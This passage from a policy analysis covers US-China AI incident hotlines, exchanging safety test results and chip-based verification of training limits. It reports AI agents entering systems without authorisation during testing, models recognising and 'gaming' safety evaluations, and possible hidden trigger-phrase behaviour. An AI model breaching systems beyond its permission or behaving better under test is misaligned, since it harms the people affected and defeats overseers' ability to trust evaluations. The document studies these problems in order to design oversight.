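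The equipment worked on all three occasions. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silence to how the Chinese system makes decisions. She says nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer" (quoted in Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). If she is right, better equipment would change little. It might help to let a junior officer in Beijing confirm that a warning had arrived without commenting on its contents.

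In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren point to a more encouraging precedent with China, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. They want a similar standing dialogue on AI, set up before a crisis.

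### Choosing a threshold

Under Bessent's "national security" test, the sender decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and will usually have reasons to decide that an embarrassing one is not. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. But if the threshold were so low that every faulty chatbot prompted a message, the officials receiving the messages would soon stop reading them carefully.

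One alternative is to report when an AI system run from one country enters a government or essential-service computer system in the other without permission. Two hostile readers could usually agree on whether that had happened. Three cases from 2026 show where the two thresholds differ.

The Australian portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June belonged to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent got into non-public parts of a statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Lim and Kok report that in July about 700 OpenAI agents working together hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. The third case involved no break-in. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on CNN's reporting, a US Special Operations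 analyst used a language model that spring to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force.

| Case | "National security event" | Unauthorised entry into a government or essential system |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare service, if it had been Chinese | Arguable, since the damage seems to have been small | Yes |
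| Hugging Face, as it happened | Arguable, given the scale | No, it is a private American platform |
| False report about a Chinese ship | Yes | No, the model entered nothing |

Neither OpenAI breach would clearly have required a message to Beijing, because neither victim was Chinese. Hugging Face is the harder case because Chinese developers publish models there and Chinese companies download them, so Beijing would have wanted to know whether the agents had altered any files. A rule about entry into the other country's systems would not cover this case, so it would need an extra clause for services both countries depend on.

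Probably no reporting threshold would have led Washington to disclose the ship incident, because it had strong reasons not to tell Beijing that a language model's mistake had nearly led it to board a Chinese vessel. If American forces had already been on their way, an officer might have used a military line to call off the boarding and explain, but that would not have required an AI rule.

The Medicare breach also shows how late a warning can arrive. Australia's government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, and OpenAI had told Washington no sooner than it told Canberra, the warning would have reached Beijing nearly three months after the event. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim was American too, so Washington could have notified Beijing as soon as either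 company reported it.

### Who answers, what they send, and when

Asia Society's analysts list nine possible US contact points, from the Treasury to the NSA, and find that none is clearly responsible for the subject. The State Department's risk reduction centre looks like the best place to receive messages, because it already has secure lines, translators and staff on duty overnight. It would need a technical partner, since its officers can't be expected to read server logs.

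In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department has AI in its formal portfolio, as Baptista and Chen note, but it cannot give orders to other ministries. The CAC is better placed to reach a hacked company or hospital. A sensible arrangement would pair a diplomatic desk with a technical one in each capital and send every message to both at the same time.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents instead. He worries that one side's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side might mistake the reaction for an attack. That is a good reason for the two militaries to have a line, but commercial developers caused both breaches described above. A Chinese colonel who got a call about a civilian hospital would have to pass it to someone else. The military line would suit an incident such as a runaway military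 drone, the example used in an earlier Lawfare article arguing for such a hotline.

**Message format.** A short fixed form, like those the nuclear centres use, lets both sides agree on translations in advance. It also spares officials from having to draft diplomatic language under pressure. The form should let the sender write "not known", so that missing information doesn't delay the message. Jiang suggests that a government could describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, and these would be useful options to include on the form. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, adds that agreeing on a form would make both governments think through technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided.

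Reporting deadlines usually have two stages, because an early report will often be partly wrong and a complete one will be late. For instance, the sender could have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller account 72 hours after that. The first deadline should run from when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident, because a developer can put off being certain for a long time. The receiver might only have to confirm receipt within two hours. Deadlines like these shorten only the delay between discovery and disclosure, so they don't help with an intrusion the developer hasn't noticed.

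**Protection of secrets.** The receiver needs times, network addresses and advice on what to disconnect, but not the model's weights or the developer's test methods. Software flaws are harder to report safely. If the agent got in through a flaw that nobody else knows about, describing it to Beijing would help the victim but also give Chinese hackers a new way to break into computers. Washington could tell the software's maker first and advise the victim to take the machine offline until a fix was ready.

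Chinese officials also face the risk that an ordinary incident report contains a state secret. The leadership could solve this by ruling in advance that anything entered in the form's agreed fields may be released. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, recommends starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, before negotiating detailed disclosure rules.

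Operators of the Moscow line sent test messages every hour, so they would have noticed a fault well before a crisis. The AI desks could send one every day. They should also rehearse whole incidents a few times a year. These rehearsals would show whether the officer in Beijing is really allowed to press "received" without asking a minister. Public cases such as the Medicare breach would make good first exercises because neither side would have to reveal anything new.

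Al-Sayed considers a channel modelled on the nuclear centres pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. A government knows in advance when it will test a missile, but it may not know about an incident involving AI that its companies run. Some of the 2026 hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported them.

The strongest remedy is a law that makes developers tell the contact point about foreign intrusions within hours. Companies would report more readily if the law protected them from punishment based only on their own report, but too much protection would excuse carelessness. Without a law, the US government could ask for the same reporting in its testing agreements with developers, though those that declined to sign would not have to report. The Chinese government can order its companies to report, but it might still hear late if an engineer or a local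 official is afraid to deliver bad news.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose both governments have adopted the arrangements described above, and an American developer is testing how well an agent can break into a simulated network. A misconfigured server lets the agent reach the real internet, where it finds the appointment system of a hospital in Chengdu, guesses a weak password and logs in.

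| Hours since entry | Washington | Beijing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday 21:00 | Saturday 09:00 | The agent logs in. |
| 5 | Saturday 02:00 | Saturday 14:00 | The developer's monitoring flags the traffic, and an engineer stops the agent. |
| 8 | Saturday 05:00 | Saturday 17:00 | Engineers trace the address to the hospital and call the American contact point. |
| 10 | Saturday 07:00 | Saturday 19:00 | The American desk sends the first message. |
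| 11 | Saturday 08:00 | Saturday 20:00 | The Chinese desk confirms receipt, and the CAC calls the hospital. |
| 14 | Saturday 11:00 | Saturday 23:00 | The hospital disconnects the server and finds the logins. |
| 82 | Tuesday 07:00 | Tuesday 19:00 | The American desk sends the follow-up. |

The first message might read:

> On Saturday, from about 09:00 to 14:00 Beijing time, an AI agent run by a US company entered the appointment system of a hospital in Chengdu. The incident was accidental, has stopped, and is under investigation. The company was testing the agent and reports that it did not select the hospital. We have found no involvement by any US agency, but we are still checking. We do not know whether the agent copied or changed patient data, or whether it entered other systems. We advise disconnecting the appointment server now and comparing patient records with a backup made before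 09:00. We have attached the network addresses the agent used, the account it logged in with, and the exact times. Please confirm receipt. We will send a full account within 72 hours, and write at once if we learn of any danger to patients.

The line on the government's role is the hardest to write. A flat denial would reassure the other side more, but the duty officer cannot have asked every intelligence agency by early Saturday morning, and a denial that later proved false would destroy trust in the channel.

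The follow-up should fill the gaps in the first message and correct its mistakes. In this case, the sender names the company and reports that the agent copied 312 appointment records but altered none. The sender also admits that the agent tried two other Chinese addresses, which the first message omitted, and explains the cause and the repair. Finally, the sender asks whether China wants the copied records preserved as evidence or deleted.

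Beijing can check much of this itself. The hospital's logs should show the same account, addresses and times. Backups will show whether anyone altered the records, and Chinese network operators can look for the same addresses elsewhere. If the traffic continued after 14:00, the claim that the engineer stopped the agent is false.

Chinese investigators cannot confirm from these logs that the intrusion was an accident. A precise message proves that the sender knows about the break-in, but an American spy agency that had carried it out would know the same details. The investigators also cannot confirm that the company deleted its copies, or that no one in the US government looked at them first.

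An early warning is better evidence of good faith than a late one. At hour 10 the hospital had noticed nothing, so a spy agency that admitted to the intrusion would have given up access it could have kept. If the same message had come a day after the hospital found the logins, the sender would have given up nothing by sending it, and it would have looked more like an excuse. A determined agency might still give up its access to one unimportant hospital to make its excuses more believable.

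Without the channel, the hospital might have found the logins days later, traced them to an American address and told the police. Chinese officials have publicly accused the NSA of hacking before, and they would probably have suspected it first.

### How the channel could fail

The channel is most likely to fail because one government stays silent. A government may not report an accident it expects to stay hidden. If it does report, the other government may not reply, as in 1999 and 2023. Unanswered test messages would at least show in advance that the receiving desk does not work. Unreported accidents are harder to detect, because a year without reports could mean either that there were no accidents or that none were reported.

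Late notice of an incident can do more harm than no notice if it arrives after the victim has blamed someone. Officials who have publicly accused a foreign government do not like to retract the accusation, and the sender will look as though it explained only because it had been caught.

An incident can be blamed on the wrong country even when both sides are honest. A criminal in a third country could run an American model on rented American servers, and the first evidence would point to the United States. A dishonest government could also spy on purpose and then report a runaway agent. That excuse might work once or twice, but it would not be believed if the reported accidents kept hitting defence laboratories. Mistaking a real accident for an attack could also be very dangerous. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear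 attacks with strategic effects. A stray agent in a military command network would be much more dangerous than one in a hospital.

Either side could also misuse the messages. American intelligence could learn from the hospital's reply how quickly China detects intrusions and which records it can restore. A Chinese official could publish the first message as an American confession, and a US senator could do the same with a Chinese one. Keeping replies short would limit what intelligence agencies can learn. To discourage publication, the governments could agree that neither will publish a message without the other's consent, though that would also let each government hide a company's failings from its own public. Either could break this agreement, but would probably receive much less candid messages afterwards.

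Some sceptics doubt the project without assuming bad faith. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks the two governments could easily set up a notification mechanism but questions whether they will use it effectively. He adds that it leaves out the private sector and will do little to slow the race between companies. Some Americans want the talks to achieve more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that limit what both countries develop. The Brookings analysis argues that this treats a dialogue about risk as an arms control negotiation.

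Defenders of the channel mostly accept these limits. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers shared vulnerability a sufficient basis for it. Sun expects agreed contact points, incident categories and emergency procedures to help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, similarly calls a light but formal mechanism relatively achievable. Chan thinks even a limited official dialogue matters, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top".

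The history of the Moscow line supports Sun. The superpowers set it up eight months after nearly going to war, and Johnson used it because he feared what Moscow might do if he kept quiet. But shared vulnerability gives a government a reason to call only when it thinks keeping quiet is more dangerous than admitting an embarrassing incident. That was true of the hospital, where the Chinese would probably have found the intrusion and might have blamed the NSA. If a developer lost control of a model inside its own data centre and recovered it before anyone outside noticed, fear of retaliation would give nobody a reason to report it, even though the other country might badly want to know.

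## Choosing what to disclose without inspections

An incident report to the other government covers one failure after it has happened. In ordinary times, the two governments could also tell each other what they consider dangerous, how they test for it and what the tests found, without admitting inspectors. But the sender would choose what to include, so the receiver would need a way to judge how much of it is false or flattering.

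### Six things to exchange

A risk threshold is the level of capability or harm at which someone has to act. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting dangerous capabilities.

| What one side sends | What it reveals | What could go wrong | Can the receiver check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | How a government divides up the subject | Shared words hide a disagreement | Yes, against the sender's own laws and standards |
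| Risk thresholds | What the sender fears | An attacker learns what the sender cannot defend | Not whether anyone acts on them |
| Safety frameworks | What a developer promises to do | The paper looks better than the practice | Rarely, beyond the text itself |
| Evaluation methods | What the sender knows how to measure | The receiver trains a model on the test | Yes, by trying them |
| Test results | What a model does or refuses to do | The sender reports only the good ones | Only on models it can run |
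| Safety research | How scientists try to control models | The rival's models become more capable | Usually, by repeating the experiment |

Definitions are the easiest thing to share, and the two countries already agree more than their rhetoric implies. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents line by line and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Most of these documents addressed domestic readers, so neither side was writing to please the other. But the documents were collected in April 2024, and Washington has since rescinded the most important American one, Biden's executive order on AI.

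The two sides can also agree on a category without noticing that they have different ideas of what belongs in it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many senses. A promise to share research on loss of control would mean little until both sides had worked through some examples.

Evaluation methods are more useful to disclose, but also more sensitive. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train a model to carry them out. Research into how models work internally has also occasionally led to more efficient designs, which don't improve safety and are particularly useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

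Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to rank the options by whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judged research on verification methods and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, and a verification method confirms a claim that someone has already made. Similarly, in the early 1960s the United States could give the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

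Verification research is risky too, because one side could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and his colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Nobody has measured these risks, so their ranking is a reasoned judgement. It puts evaluations, which Bessent says he wants to discuss, in the riskier half. The two governments could avoid this risk by sharing procedures, such as how many times to repeat a test, and keeping the most dangerous questions private.

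### What developers publish now

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that has campaigned for a pause in frontier AI development, has outside experts grade AI companies twice a year. For the December 2025 edition, the panel used public material and a survey that five of the eight companies answered (Fortune, 2025). A company that does careful work without disclosing it will therefore score badly. This is less of a flaw for a foreign government, which can't see undisclosed work either.

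The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) graded companies on information sharing. Anthropic got an A-, OpenAI a B, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek a C- each, Alibaba a D+ and Meta a D-, so all three Chinese companies did better than Meta. However, DeepSeek and Alibaba failed on safety frameworks, and no company in either country got more than a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten human survival. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the experts also credited Chinese firms with stronger baseline accountability on some points because Chinese law requires them to label AI content and report incidents.

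The July 2026 edition covered nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe) failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A safety framework that a company can rewrite at any time shows a rival only what the company currently intends.

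Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on openness, out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when the index covered Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The indicators and the list of companies had changed, so the fall overstates how much less any one developer disclosed. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models after release.

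China also has a regular official source of test results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it doesn't name the models in most of the results. American readers can learn that Chinese testers look for these risks and find them, but they can't match those unnamed results to a model and repeat the test. Naming the models, at least those anyone can download, would be an easy first disclosure.

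### Testing a rival's released models

Open weights let the receiver skip the sender's account altogether. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented servers. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of the scores show where the difference came from:

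| Test | Who can see the questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Anyone | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Anyone | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | A few outsiders | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Only CAISI | 60% | 44% |

CAISI reran the science test and got the score that DeepSeek had published, so DeepSeek did not invent that score. DeepSeek could not have reported a PortBench result, because CAISI keeps that test private. The gap may exist because DeepSeek chose flattering tests, or because public test questions ended up in its training data, which would raise scores even if nobody meant to deceive. CAISI chose its own tests before it saw the results, to guard against the suspicion that it had picked them selectively.

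Outside testers can also supply results that a developer didn't publish. Z.ai published no results on cyberattacks or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran its own tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so the refusal results measure only how easily a user can misuse the model by prompting it.

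In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 got an average of 17 steps into a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes published before the weights were due out, and they could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The simulated network also had no defenders. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing company Irregular, separately reached similar conclusions, which makes the findings harder to dismiss. It also found that K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2 but still failed the hardest tasks.

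A Chinese reader could still object to CAISI as the tester. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, its parent institute, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". Nobody in Beijing can check PortBench. CAISI's evaluations were reportedly paused in June 2026, but it published both of its assessments of Chinese models in July, so the pause evidently did not apply to Chinese models.

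None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and CAISI explains its settings in detail, but those settings affect the results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. American companies also gave CAISI versions of their models with some safeguards switched off for the capability tests. A Chinese institute has no such arrangement, and it can't download the weights of most leading American models.

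The measured gap between Chinese and American models can also depend on the test used. In October, China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores. By then, Chinese developers had released newer models than the ones CAISI tested. Models with similar average scores can also be several months apart on hard tasks. If the two governments ever tie an obligation to being "at the frontier", they will have to choose the test first.

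Even a perfect test of public weights leaves much of a developer's work hidden. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists the number of layers and the number of parameters, 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion are used for any given word. These figures don't show what text the model was trained on. The weights don't show whether the developer has a stronger model in-house, or whether it uses that model to write the next one. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't catch. For example, a model could contain a hidden instruction that takes effect only when the input contains a rare phrase. American models could contain one too.

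### Swapping results of the same test

Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory agree on 100 tasks that each ask a model to help break into a computer. Developers in each country run the tasks on their own models, and the two institutes exchange the percentage of tasks each model helped with. Everyone would like to report a low number. Say one Chinese model actually helps with 20 of the 100 tasks.

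A model's developer could report a lower score without lying about any answer. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so if the result on each task is independent of the others, the score will usually fall between 12 and 28. A developer that ran the test ten times and sent only the lowest score would typically report about 14.

Or it could lie, by marking ten of the 20 as refusals and reporting 10%. If the Americans can run the model themselves, they don't need to repeat every task. Rerunning ten tasks chosen at random gives them a 67% chance of including at least one false entry, and rerunning 20 gives them 90%. They should repeat each task several times, because a single different answer could be chance.

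| What makes the score look too good | What the receiver can do | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The sender picks the best of many runs | Agree on the number of runs, and rerun public models | Practice runs on closed models |
| The sender drops awkward tasks | Require a result for every task | Very little |
| The sender tests a safer model than the one people use | Name the exact version, and compare it with the public one | Models used only inside a company |
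| The sender trains the model to refuse these tasks | Add new tasks on the day | Misuse that neither side thought to test |
| The model notices that it is being tested | Disguise the tasks as ordinary work | An unknown amount |

The last row is the most worrying because the sender may be honest. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. If models on both sides behave better under test, the two institutes could exchange truthful results and both be misled. Both have an interest in solving this problem, and sharing a method for disguising tests would reveal few secrets.

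The swap could be more convincing if the developer sent the other side a digital fingerprint of its complete results before publishing a model's weights. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. After publication, the developer would hand over the file and the receiver would rerun a sample. This would keep the developer from changing its results unnoticed after seeing what outsiders have found, though it wouldn't prove that the original results were honest.

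A record of accurate reports on open models would be some reason to believe the same developer's reports on a closed model, but not a strong reason, because the developer knows which results the other side can check.

This works much better for Washington, which is the main political difficulty. The leading Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American ones mostly don't, so CAISI could catch a false Chinese score but Shanghai could seldom catch a false American one. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts exchanges of evaluation methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese AI safety, reported her view in its newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (aisafetychina,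 2026). American developers could meet part of this objection by running Chinese testers' tasks on models already on sale while the testers watched.

### How much to ask for

Most people who have proposed exchanges want to begin with testing. They disagree about whether disclosure should lead to limits and what has to change in the wider relationship first.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own models safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and the two share information about threats and testing methods where it helps. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He thinks Americans could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models. In his view, the two sides can hold talks without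 trusting each other's intentions, because an expert can tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk.

That is probably true, and it would be easy to check. An American could ask a Chinese tester how to stop a model from recognising a test, and a vague reply would be informative. A good reply would show that somebody in China knows how, but not that any developer does it.

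Brookings analysts Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want government technical experts to meet regularly, with no concessions on either side. They would keep chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. The experts could discuss how to make open models more secure, but the analysts say Washington should not use the talks to press China to restrict its open models. MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as an example to follow, since each country kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons for its own reasons and the leaders negotiated only the announcement. Such agreements are easier to reach but less valuable. If both sides would have acted the same way regardless, the statement did not change their behaviour, though it may still have eased some fears.

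In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals. She suggests that the two governments list the kinds of infrastructure they want to protect and the AI-enabled cyber operations they consider unacceptable, and that a joint working group compare evaluation methods. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting, and criticises Beijing for not publishing its own agenda. Sheehan says the Americans should walk away if China offers safety only in exchange for chips. This is compatible with Xiao's request, because a government can postpone a new sanction by a fortnight without lifting existing ones.

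Starting with criminal misuse suits both governments because neither has to admit that its own models might be the problem. But a misuse test measures a developer's safeguards no matter who the user is, so the results would soon draw attention to the companies.

A RAND paper of May 2026, summarised by Society Speaks (2026), offers an option for people who think cooperation is premature. It sets out five lines of work that would prepare the United States to engage later if its interests changed. Some of this work would be useful even if the talks collapsed, because the United States needs better tests for its own models.

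The boldest proposal is in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. It calls on the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow frontier development, and to set up a working group on how to do it. It also calls on both to publish their latest research on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and on controlling models. The United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open models safer.

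Whether that is right depends on how much the research also increases capability, and nobody can work out Sheehan's 25% and 2% before the rival has used the research. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, which began as a way to make models behave and also made them much more useful. A sensible rule would be to publish results about failures and how to detect them immediately, but to have someone outside the laboratory review new training techniques before publication.

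Slowing down faces a harder objection. Bessent said on September 8 that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". China's state broadcaster had recently argued that Washington should investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress replies that much of this is already happening, since Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. But a state law that has not taken effect is unlikely to satisfy Beijing. Each government is waiting for the other to go first, and neither has said what evidence would convince it that the other had done so.

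### What unofficial talks have produced

In Track II talks, scholars, scientists and former officials meet without government authority. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 rounds on AI since October 2019 and published three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits these talks with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva. That meeting achieved little, so this is evidence only that unofficial talks can help bring officials together. A glossary is a modest result for nearly seven years of talks, but one would have helped with the September texts, which leave "SI incidents" undefined.

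The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, have gone further on substance. At a meeting in Ditchley, England, the scientists called for coordinated action. In Beijing, they then named red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without control and deceiving regulators. Later, in Venice, they called for research into ways of verifying claims about AI.

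These red lines improve on the Shenzhen understanding in what they forbid, but they are weaker in whom they bind, because the scientists can commit only themselves. They are also hard to verify. A developer could check its own records to see whether a model had copied itself to another server, but a foreign government would have to take the developer's word for it. The scientists' call for verification research may therefore prove more useful than the red lines, even though the red lines got more attention.

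Xiao says that experts on both sides share similar fears. She has attended many of their meetings and should know, but people who worry about AI are also the most likely to attend, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the generals and trade officials who stay away think. Some groups have tried to reach people closer to power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes an American visit to China, just before the May summit, to discuss loss of control. Xiao adds that Chinese and American researchers are getting fewer chances to meet, and suggests meeting online or in third countries.

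### Anthropic's delayed training run

A developer can also disclose information through its actions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues.

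An analyst in Beijing can't see whether the run has started. An outright lie is unlikely, because many Anthropic employees would know about it. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for this kind of restraint, so some of those employees would probably object to a fake. The analyst can therefore be fairly confident that the delay is real, but can't tell why Anthropic chose it. Anthropic might be willing to give up part of its lead for safety. It might also have needed the six weeks anyway, or hoped to persuade Chinese developers to slow down while it carried on with other work.

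The announcement should change the analyst's mind more if a company unwilling to accept a serious loss for safety would have been unlikely to make it. Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance that Anthropic would accept such a loss at 30%. Suppose also that a willing company would announce a short delay with a probability of 80%, and that a company that only wanted to look responsible would do so with a probability of 40%, because it would lose little. The analyst's estimate should then rise to 46%. A year's delay would mean a much larger loss. If the probabilities for that were 60% and 5%, the estimate should rise from 30% to 84%.

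The numbers are invented, but some evidence suggests that the real delay sacrificed little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic was also among the companies that had weakened earlier promises to pause. The decision binds only one company, so OpenAI and Google can go on training, and the US government has promised nothing.

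Anthropic could make its next delay more informative without admitting foreign inspectors. It could announce the planned start date and size of a training run in advance, so that outsiders knew what it was postponing, and pay an independent auditor to confirm when the run began. Beijing might not trust an American auditor, but it would have the auditor's word as well as the company's. A Chinese developer that responded with its own delay would be harder to believe, because its employees and auditors are less free to contradict it.

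## Verifying limits on large-scale AI training

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI development start from the fact that the hardware used for training is harder to hide than the software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to house the chips, while the finished model and the code that trained it fit on a few disks. An analyst in Beijing might therefore be able to find the data centre where Anthropic's next training run would take place, even if they can't tell whether the run has started.

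Neither China nor the United States has publicly offered the other a limit on large-scale AI training. The methods for checking such a limit come mostly from think tanks and engineers, who have worked out several in detail but tested few.

### Why most proposals count chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favors having governments track chips rather than electricity or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up very little space.

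Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without permission. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that training runs at 40% of that speed.

1. Each chip does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.
2. The run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.
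3. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips.
4. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, they draw about 40 megawatts.

The developer could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days.

### Checking a sample of the chips

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million of them to China. Suppose China declared 1.12 million chips, each as fast as an H100, and 1% of them were no longer at their declared locations. Those 11,200 missing chips could complete the 10²⁶ run in about 260 days.

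If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that 300 random entries are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The total number of chips makes almost no difference, and 300 checks would also be enough for ten million chips. The share of false entries matters much more. If only 0.1% were false, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 entries for the same chance of finding one.

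Honest owners make mistakes too. If clerical errors affect one entry in 1,000, a sample of 300 will include at least one error about a quarter of the time. A single missing chip should therefore lead to a larger sample rather than an accusation. The bigger limitation is that sampling from a list cannot reveal chips the owner left off it.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the developer says it is, that this work obeys the rules, that the declared data centres do nothing else, and that there are no undeclared ones. A cheat who knows which check is weakest will try to evade that one, so if inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites, their chance of catching such a cheat is about 30%.

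### What each method can show

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification that could each work largely independently. Three use technology: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellites, cameras and inspections as supplements because a determined state could evade them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) relies more on inspections and argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

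| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
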